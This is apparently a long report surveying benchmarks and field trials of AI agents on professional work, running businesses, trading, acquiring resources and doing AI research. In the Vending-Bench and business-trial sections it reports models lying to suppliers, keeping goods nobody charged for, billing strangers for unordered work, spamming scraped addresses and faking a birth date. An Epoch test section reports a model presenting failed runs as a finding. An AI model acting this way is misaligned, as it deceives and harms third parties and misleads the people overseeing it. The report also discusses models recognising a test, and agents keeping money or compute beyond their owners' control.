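The grading was not perfectly blind, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Style also affected the grades, since GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points when the researchers told it to check its formatting.

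The tasks themselves are a bigger limitation. Each one supplies all the context in a single request, whereas a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding to write a brief. The researchers also left out work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people.

OpenAI found that models did the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but these figures exclude the time people spend checking the results. If checking takes one hour, and the expert does the whole seven-hour task whenever the model's work isn't good enough, the expected time is 1 + 7(1 − p) hours, where p is the model's success rate. That is 4.7 hours at the launch score and 2.1 hours at GPT-5.5's score. The latter is a little over three times as fast as the expert working alone.

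### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of whole projects that AI systems complete. Its 240 projects include product animations, architectural drawings, music arrangements and data analysis, and most are past work by freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost an average of $633.

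An agent receives the client's brief and input files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

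The best agent in October 2025 automated 2.5% of projects. This result probably understated what models could do, since Brand and Burnham report that agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results from July 2026, when agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

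The test has 240 projects, so Fable 5's score is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 21%. An early result covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported that Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the missing projects.

The testers gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project. If it had used the full budget every time, spending would have come to about $950 per accepted project, more than the average freelancer charged. Actual spending was lower, because the testers set the limit so that most projects would finish within it.

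| Test | Best score at launch | Latest scores reported here | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (September 2025) | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 | 6.3% |

### Why both scores can be right

GPT-5.5 took both tests, so differences between models can't explain the gap between 84.9% and 6.3%.

Errors add up over long projects, as they do in long games and cyberattacks. If a project had 17 independent parts and GPT-5.5 succeeded at each 84.9% of the time, it would complete only about 6% of such projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI did not fall as the human completion time rose. Agents could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This is also why time horizons are a poor way to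 measure performance on the RLI.

The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its deliverables are usually text or office files. The RLI includes only projects that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer, so it leans heavily towards images, video and 3D models. It also excludes back-end programming, at which AI models are relatively strong. Each test therefore covers only part of remote work, and GDPval covers the part that suits language models.

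A client who needs to use a deliverable may also find faults that aren't visible at a glance. For one RLI project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety made many errors in the agents' favour. The Center had calibrated it on earlier models, where its scores matched those of human graders, but it gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human graders gave. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Scores from AI graders are therefore better evidence of how models compare than of whether their work would satisfy a client.

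Extra files can make even short tasks hard. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, sets tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours. The files an agent needs are mixed in with duplicates and half-finished work from unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham put the top score in February 2026 at 30%. At that time, the top score on GDPval, which has much longer tasks, was 74%. Mercor had also used language models to make the tasks in APEX-Agents harder, so the extra files may explain only part of the difference.

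### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

GDPval and the RLI don't test whether a model can learn what colleagues consider good work, as an employee must, so Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and got one attempt without human help.

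Epoch AI's staff graded the models' work against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. In the November results, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although they are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

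Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. In November, models reused existing ideas in research tasks, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to correct themselves.

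A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the job, because the missing items may be the hardest ones and someone still has to find and fix every mistake. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of these deliverables if an employee had submitted it.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, models will keep failing the test even as AI takes over more office work. Allowing only one attempt is also stricter than normal employment, where a new hire would usually get comments on a first draft. With only 11 tasks from one research organisation, the test is more useful for showing how models fail than for estimating how much office work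 they can do.

### Choosing the most valuable work

GDPval gives weight to occupations that make up a large part of the economy today. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks, on November 1, 2026. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that expensive models will have most of their effect in a few fields, so they left out sectors such as government and real estate. They instead chose fields including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, materials science and AI systems' improvement of AI.

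This choice makes GDPx a poor guide to the average office job but a better one to power-relevant capabilities. A model that became excellent at designing chips might score barely higher on GDPval, yet it would be very valuable to a company or government short of chips.

Scores on GDPx are low. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, got 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.9%. These figures are not comparable with GDPval's, because finance and law tasks on GDPx give no credit for partly correct work. Refusals also lower the scores, since safety filters stop some models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A refusal is no more useful to a member of the public than a failure, but the overall score understates what a model can do for a developer that can switch the filters off.

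Astra beat Fable on GDPx but finished far behind it in the test at Epoch AI's office. The results are compatible because the two tests share few tasks, but a firm choosing a model would learn little from a single ranking.

### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Unlike GDPval's self-contained requests, medical diagnosis requires a model to decide what information to seek. In a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026, the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

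The second comparison is more informative about ordinary practice, because a generalist would normally refer very hard journal cases to a specialist. The 33-point gap on more typical cases is also hard to attribute to obscure diseases. But a simulated patient answers every question and cannot deteriorate while the doctor is thinking. The study also measured only diagnosis, while a physician has to examine people, persuade them to accept treatment and notice when it isn't working. The study is strong evidence of skill at one valuable part of a doctor's job, but it provides no direct evidence about the health of real patients.

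### When developers could use AI

In the best-known field study of AI at work, METR's 2025 trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

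These developers already knew the code, and that kind of familiarity let METR's own maintainers fix problems many times faster than contractors could. Someone new to the code might have gained from the same tools. The error in the developers' estimates matters beyond this study, because many surveys of AI's benefits simply ask people how much time they save.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models, by contrast, probably made developers materially faster. However, METR now considers its trial design unreliable because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. They expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand.

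For example, suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. But if developers withhold two thirds of the tasks on which AI helps, those tasks make up only a quarter of what remains, and the measured saving is 12.5%.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once. A person who supervises three agents for two hours and gets three finished tasks has spent an average of 40 minutes on each, but timing any one task would give two hours. Randomly assigning whole teams to work with or without AI for several weeks would avoid both problems, though few companies would agree to take AI away from half their programmers.

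### Customer support, hours and pay

Customer support is easier to measure because companies already count how many problems each worker resolves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the worker decided what to send. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and did better work, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

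The assistant was introduced in stages, which let the researchers compare workers who had it with similar workers who were still waiting for it, though this was not a randomised trial. The pattern fits METR's early result: people gained most from AI when they lacked knowledge that the system could supply. Experts might still gain from stronger models, since both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

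*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any of 11 occupations where they seemed especially useful. The study linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their earnings and hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, roughly an hour in a 37-hour week, but little of that gain reached their wages.

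The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when most people used chatbots to draft text and look things up, so they are poor evidence about agents that can complete a day's work. But they show that an employer can widely adopt a useful tool without its staff producing much more, if the tool speeds up only a small part of each job.

### Ratings

Frontier AI systems are rated "level with professionals" on single, self-contained pieces of work made of text, figures and office files. GDPval's graders preferred the best models' work to that of experienced people, but no test has compared it with the work of the best people in each occupation. On the visual and audio projects that make up most of the Remote Labor Index, the systems are rated "below professionals" because even Fable 5 failed on more than four projects in five.

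AI systems also rate "below professionals" on whole jobs. The most direct evidence is Epoch AI's test, in which models fell short on parts of a job. It did not test whether they could hold a job for months. The rating is least certain for jobs made up mainly of short, well-specified tasks, which the work at Epoch AI does not represent. A fairer test would put models and people in the same positions, give both the same feedback, and measure how much time colleagues spent correcting each.

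## Making money and acquiring resources autonomously

An agent acquires resources autonomously when it gains money, computing power or accounts without a person directing each step, and keeps control of their use. Money that the agent's owner can withdraw at any time does not count, because the owner controls it.

The revenue that AI earns for its developer shows that AI is a valuable product, but not that an agent could cover its own costs. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Customers paid that money for access to Claude, and people at Anthropic decide how to spend it. The trials below tested whether agents could get money by trading with people, though agents could also get it by hacking.

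### Vending-Bench

The best-known test is a simulated vending machine business from the testing company Andon Labs. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave an agent $500 and charged it $2 a day for the machine's location. A run works like this:

1. The agent searches the web for popular products and emails wholesalers. A language model writes their replies, using real information about each company.
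2. The agent orders by email, and the goods arrive a few days later.
3. A second agent, which stands in for a human helper, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects cash on request.
4. Each day, a formula works out sales from the prices, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer.
5. The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Its score is its cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

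Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $907 for OpenAI's o3-mini and $335 for GPT-4o. The only person to try the task finished with $844, which is a weak baseline because this person was new to the task and got through only 67 simulated days in five hours, while Sonnet's runs averaged more than 100. But Sonnet was unreliable and sold nothing in its worst run.

Long runs usually failed over something trivial. An agent read that a delivery was due on a certain day, tried to stock the goods that morning before they had arrived, and treated the resulting error as a crisis. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported to the FBI that it was still being charged a $2 fee. Full memory does not explain these breakdowns, since Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

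### A simulated year

The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a year and scores models only on their final bank balance. It adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515, about twice GPT-5.5's $7,524. The best models now work steadily through the whole year and get good prices from suppliers.

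Some models get lower prices by lying to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier it had been paying about 20% less than it had. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods that nobody had charged it for. A real supplier might stop selling to such a customer, or sue. Astra, however, came first without ever lying.

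GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when it had no competitors. In a version where three models run machines at the same location, it averaged $10,530.

The second version has no good human baseline. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance, but that figure doesn't come from a person playing the year.

Models have also become familiar with the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and recalled its demand formula from the published paper. Fable treated a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints as traps, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and came 12th. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a real business, while a model that exploited the formula could score too high.

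*AutoVend* (2026) lists simulated online shops and a simulated supermarket that researchers have since built. Vending-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can find customers, which is one of the hardest parts of making money, because the vending machine comes with them.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

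The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account it had made up. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discounts, but it brought them back within days.

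The second phase used newer Claude models, gave the agent, Claudius, better records of its costs and customers, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. The required checks were among the most useful changes. A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

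People still had to approve purchases, move the goods and correct the agents' bad decisions, such as agreeing to an onion contract that US law forbids. The improvement is therefore evidence of how agents perform with human help and does not show that Claude could have made a profit alone.

Customers at Anthropic liked to test the agent, but journalists were harder on it. Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the system with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. Any shop will have some customers like this, and they can all exploit a single weakness if they tell one another about it.

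Andon Labs has also tried larger businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The sales figure does not subtract costs, which included the AI agents' payments to people for physical work.

In 2026 the company gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent based on Claude models, to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired staff, according to *World's first AI store manager*. It later decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the staff policy it had written. People reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).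 By September the shop was losing money fast, but new shops often lose money, and nobody opened a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

### Starting a business from nothing

Agents without ready-made customers have done worse. The company Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing phone app, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the app gained five users and no new revenue. The agent improved the software but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people.

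In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to run a business. They sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors but no customers. When email providers blocked Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, it billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Grok 4.5 repeatedly sent advertisements to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from a public forum. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

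Andon Labs published the newest trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, on December 5, 2026. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account per business, and had 77 hours to make a profit. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

| Trial | Starting money | Time | Revenue | Loss |
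|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, existing app | $350 | 24 hours | $0 | $99.50 |
| Seven models, new businesses | $2,100 in all | 72 hours | $0 | About $360 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, five businesses | $5,000 | 77 hours | $698 | $1,013 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, five businesses | $5,000 | 77 hours | $0 | $447 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, five businesses | $5,000 | 77 hours | $128 | $1,282 |

The losses in the table exclude the cost of running the models, which can be much larger. That cost was about $2,800 in the seven-model trial. An agent that had to pay it would have run out of money long before the 72 hours ended.

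Astra ranked first in the Andon Labs trial because it spent the least. It turned away paying customers after reading the delivery rule too literally, and it asked for human help 21 times although the rules forbade it. According to Andon Labs, as reported in 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing was most profitable. A program that did nothing would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill.

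Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mainly of permit reports for builders and funeral programmes, but it spent about $1,711 and earned $698. All the sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of Fable's clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover the costs if the extra orders cost nothing to fulfil. That fits Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business. However, Fable had only three days to build a business, and the test included no human founders with the same money and deadline for comparison.

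In an earlier experiment, agents asked for donations instead of making sales. Four agents in the AI Village, a public project by the non-profit Sage, started with no capital and raised about $2,000 for charity over roughly a month in spring 2025. Viewers could advise them in a shared chat, and the agents lost a lot of time struggling to use ordinary websites. The money went to the charities, so the agents never controlled it. Some donors may have given because they found the experiment interesting, and those donations would stop if such agents became common.

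### A plan that nobody carried out

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 for a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of Mollick's time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before cities invited bids. Fable read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and drew up prices and a marketing plan.

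Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of business students had produced this at the end of a semester. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. But Mollick stopped before launch, partly because he worried that Fable would take customers' money without giving them something of quality in return.

The test is therefore good evidence of how well Fable plans a business, since a plan can be judged by reading it, but it doesn't show whether Fable can operate one. Operating a business requires getting strangers to pay, delivering what they ordered and noticing when the plan was wrong, and the agents in the real trials lost their money on these tasks. Mollick suspected that a few hours of human work a week could be enough to handle them. If so, Fable may already be valuable to someone who wants to start a business, even though it can't run one alone.

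### Trading contests

A model that trades doesn't need to find customers, because a market always has a price. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by Nof1, six models each traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 of real money for just over two weeks in autumn 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives final balances of $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and $10,489 for DeepSeek. The other four lost heavily, and GPT-5 lost around 60%. One common error was trading so often that fees cancelled out small gains, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*.

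Qwen's 22% gain sounds like skill, but luck could easily produce it. Suppose six traders have no skill and lose an average of 10% each to fees. If their results typically vary by 8% a day, they vary by about 30% over 14 days (8 × √14). Each trader then has a 14% chance of finishing at least 22% up. The chance that at least one of the six does so is

1 − 0.86⁶ ≈ 60%

This assumes that the traders' results are independent, which is questionable because the models were trading the same few coins. Still, a winning result like Qwen's would be unsurprising even if no model had any trading skill. Even a trader with a real advantage of 10 percentage points a fortnight would need about 36 fortnights, or nearly 17 months, before its average gain was clearly distinguishable from chance.

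The early leaders' later results fit this explanation. DeepSeek was up 46% at one point, according to Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, and finished up 5%. In the next season, Grok 4.20 won with a 12% gain over two weeks. Aigazine reports that shortly afterwards Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the first season's top two, were each down about 40%.

### Accounts, identity and computing power

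An agent acting for itself would also need somewhere to run and accounts to hold its money. RepliBench, AISI's 2025 set of tests, divides this problem into parts, including obtaining computing power and passing the identity checks that banks and other companies use. The best models at the time could set up rented cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. Those models are now well over a year old, so the results are only a lower limit on what current models can do.

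The December trial suggests that willingness now matters as well as ability. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and Fable would not enter a false birth date on a form, though Neon twice made one up. Such refusals protect against misuse only while the model's training remains effective, and they are weak evidence of what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

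None of the business trials tested whether an agent could keep what it had gained. The organisers supplied the bank accounts, and Bottleneck Labs could stop its agents as soon as complaints arrived. To keep money from its owner, an agent would have to hold it where neither the owner nor a bank could freeze it. It would also have to keep paying for computers, whose operators could switch it off.

### Ratings

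Frontier AI systems rate "below professionals" at running a small business without help. The best evidence comes from real shops, where agents gave away stock, forgot their own policies and relied on people to correct them. Some of that evidence is from 2025 models, so the rating could change quickly.

Starting a business, trading, and keeping control of resources are all "not fairly measured". The new businesses had no human competitors and only three days to succeed, and the trading contests were too short to separate skill from luck. Even a profitable agent would not have shown that it can keep control of resources if its owner still held the account.

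## Doing AI research tasks

An agent doing AI research has an easier start than one running a shop, because its developer supplies the computers and data, it needs no customers, and most of the work is software. Suppose a company wants its model to make fewer arithmetic mistakes. Someone has to choose a question, such as whether worked examples would help more than extra practice problems, then write code to test it, run the experiment, and watch for crashes and strange readings. If the idea works, the next step is to optimise it by raising a measured score or cutting a measured cost. Someone also has to judge the results, for example by deciding whether the model has learned arithmetic or memorised the test.

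Models are much weaker at choosing research questions and judging results than at writing code or optimising a score. A program can often check code or a score within minutes, but no such check exists for the other two tasks.

### Tasks that take people days

METR's time horizons mainly measure coding. The best 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. As models improved, METR had too few tasks that the models still failed, so Kinniment and colleagues added harder ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, by November 2026.

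METR now estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or 17 months at the new pace. The increase took about 20 months, which is reasonably close given that METR measured the two horizons on different tasks.

Forecasters have struggled to predict this trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR had rated at more than eight hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. The January forecast was much closer to the November result than the revised one. But METR's new tasks are harder, so the same models might have had a longer horizon on tasks like the old ones.

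Cotra also questions whether horizons mean much once tasks take several weeks. One person has to debug a single fault from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If every long project could be split into shorter ones, agents that could reliably do two weeks' work might be able to handle projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who never see the whole might take two months.

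METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 support that doubt. METR (2026) reports in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* that, among 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. However, it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though stronger models have appeared since.

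### Disputes over the hours

The growth in time horizons is better established than their length in hours. A horizon's accuracy depends on the human completion times used to calculate it, and Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had to use an expert's estimate of that time for 29% of the tasks in its earlier set. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR calculated that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

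Errors of that size probably make the longest horizons too long, because some tasks with the longest recorded times will only look long by chance. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR also averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If the two corrections simply multiplied, they would almost cancel out, with a combined effect between a 10% reduction and a 3% increase.

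A larger error is possible if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction would change the 27-hour estimate to anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That range is wide for anyone deciding which jobs to give an agent, but it matters less for predicting when agents will reach a given horizon, because horizons currently grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

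Doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

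The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian examines a different step, how human time is converted into difficulty for a model. Its main finding is that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, which mostly changes the horizons of models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models in the data, the new curves nearly match METR's. However, the data stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising evenly beyond that. A jump from 30 hours to 60 could be trivial or very hard.

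*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that METR's two public data releases, with 170 and 228 tasks, share 155 tasks. More data from METR therefore does not always provide independent confirmation.

### The 80% horizon

The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it is harder to estimate. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had only improved. This happened because a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole fitted curve. METR also found that fitting other reasonable curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

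Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty, and METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks of a given length, a model must also complete many of the hard ones, which is possible only if the tasks are much shorter.

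Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data found that a model usually either can do a task or can't. When a model attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's curve predicted about 60% if attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task will therefore succeed less often than the 50% success rate suggests, and an agent's owner needs to know which tasks it can do more than how long those tasks are.

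### Optimising a score

In November, METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Earlier results show how quickly models reached this level. METR's set includes difficult machine-learning tasks that it rates at eight hours, and a model passes one by matching the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. Claude Opus 4.5 failed four of the public tasks at least some of the time, with pass rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed three of them every time and the fourth 86% of the time.

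Those few tasks had a large effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon. When METR removed all of its public tasks, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR thinks the high scores are genuine and not a result of the model seeing public tasks in training, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. So a model that is especially good at optimisation will have a longer horizon on a set with more optimisation tasks.

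Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, can sometimes take the same form. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

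This is good evidence that agents can invent methods as well as adjust settings, and the human group was strong. But each failure was already measurable, so the agents could tell whether a change had helped. Comparing the agents' methods with people's ideas is also a narrower test than letting a human team run experiments and refine what worked, as the agents did. The result provides little evidence about whether agents could notice a new kind of deception that nobody yet knew how to measure.

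### Work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the most complete published figures on how often agents succeed at tasks a developer wants done. The figures cover research tasks staff handed to agents, grouped by how long each would have taken a person.

| Human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
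| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. Inference code has to be fast and fit into a large existing system, which may explain why agents did so much worse at it than at METR's self-contained coding tasks.

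These percentages are estimates, and they are harder to make than benchmark scores because each one depends on how long a person would have needed and whether the agent finished without help. If OpenAI's time estimates are about as accurate as METR's, a task listed at two to four hours could easily take a person half an hour or 16 hours.

The tasks people delegate also change as they learn what agents can do. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference coding, in equal numbers, and agents succeed at the October rates. The overall success rate would be 52%. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 65.5%, even though the agents were no better. Agents can therefore appear to improve when researchers learn to avoid their weak points, or appear to get worse when researchers trust them with harder work. Running the March agents on the October tasks would separate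 real improvement from changes in delegation.

Better choices of task probably don't explain all of the rise from 23% to 46%, given how much models improved on METR's fixed tests over the same period. The exact size of the rise is less certain.

Drawing METR's curve through the two October figures, with three and six hours as rough midpoints, gives agents at OpenAI a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The best public models had a horizon of 27 hours in METR's tests, about twelve times as long. Some of that difference may come from whose working times were used. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and they are much slower than people who already know it. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, the same agent would get a much shorter horizon there. Messier tasks probably also explain some of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much each cause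 contributes.

### Choosing questions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", but that people still set priorities and judged results.

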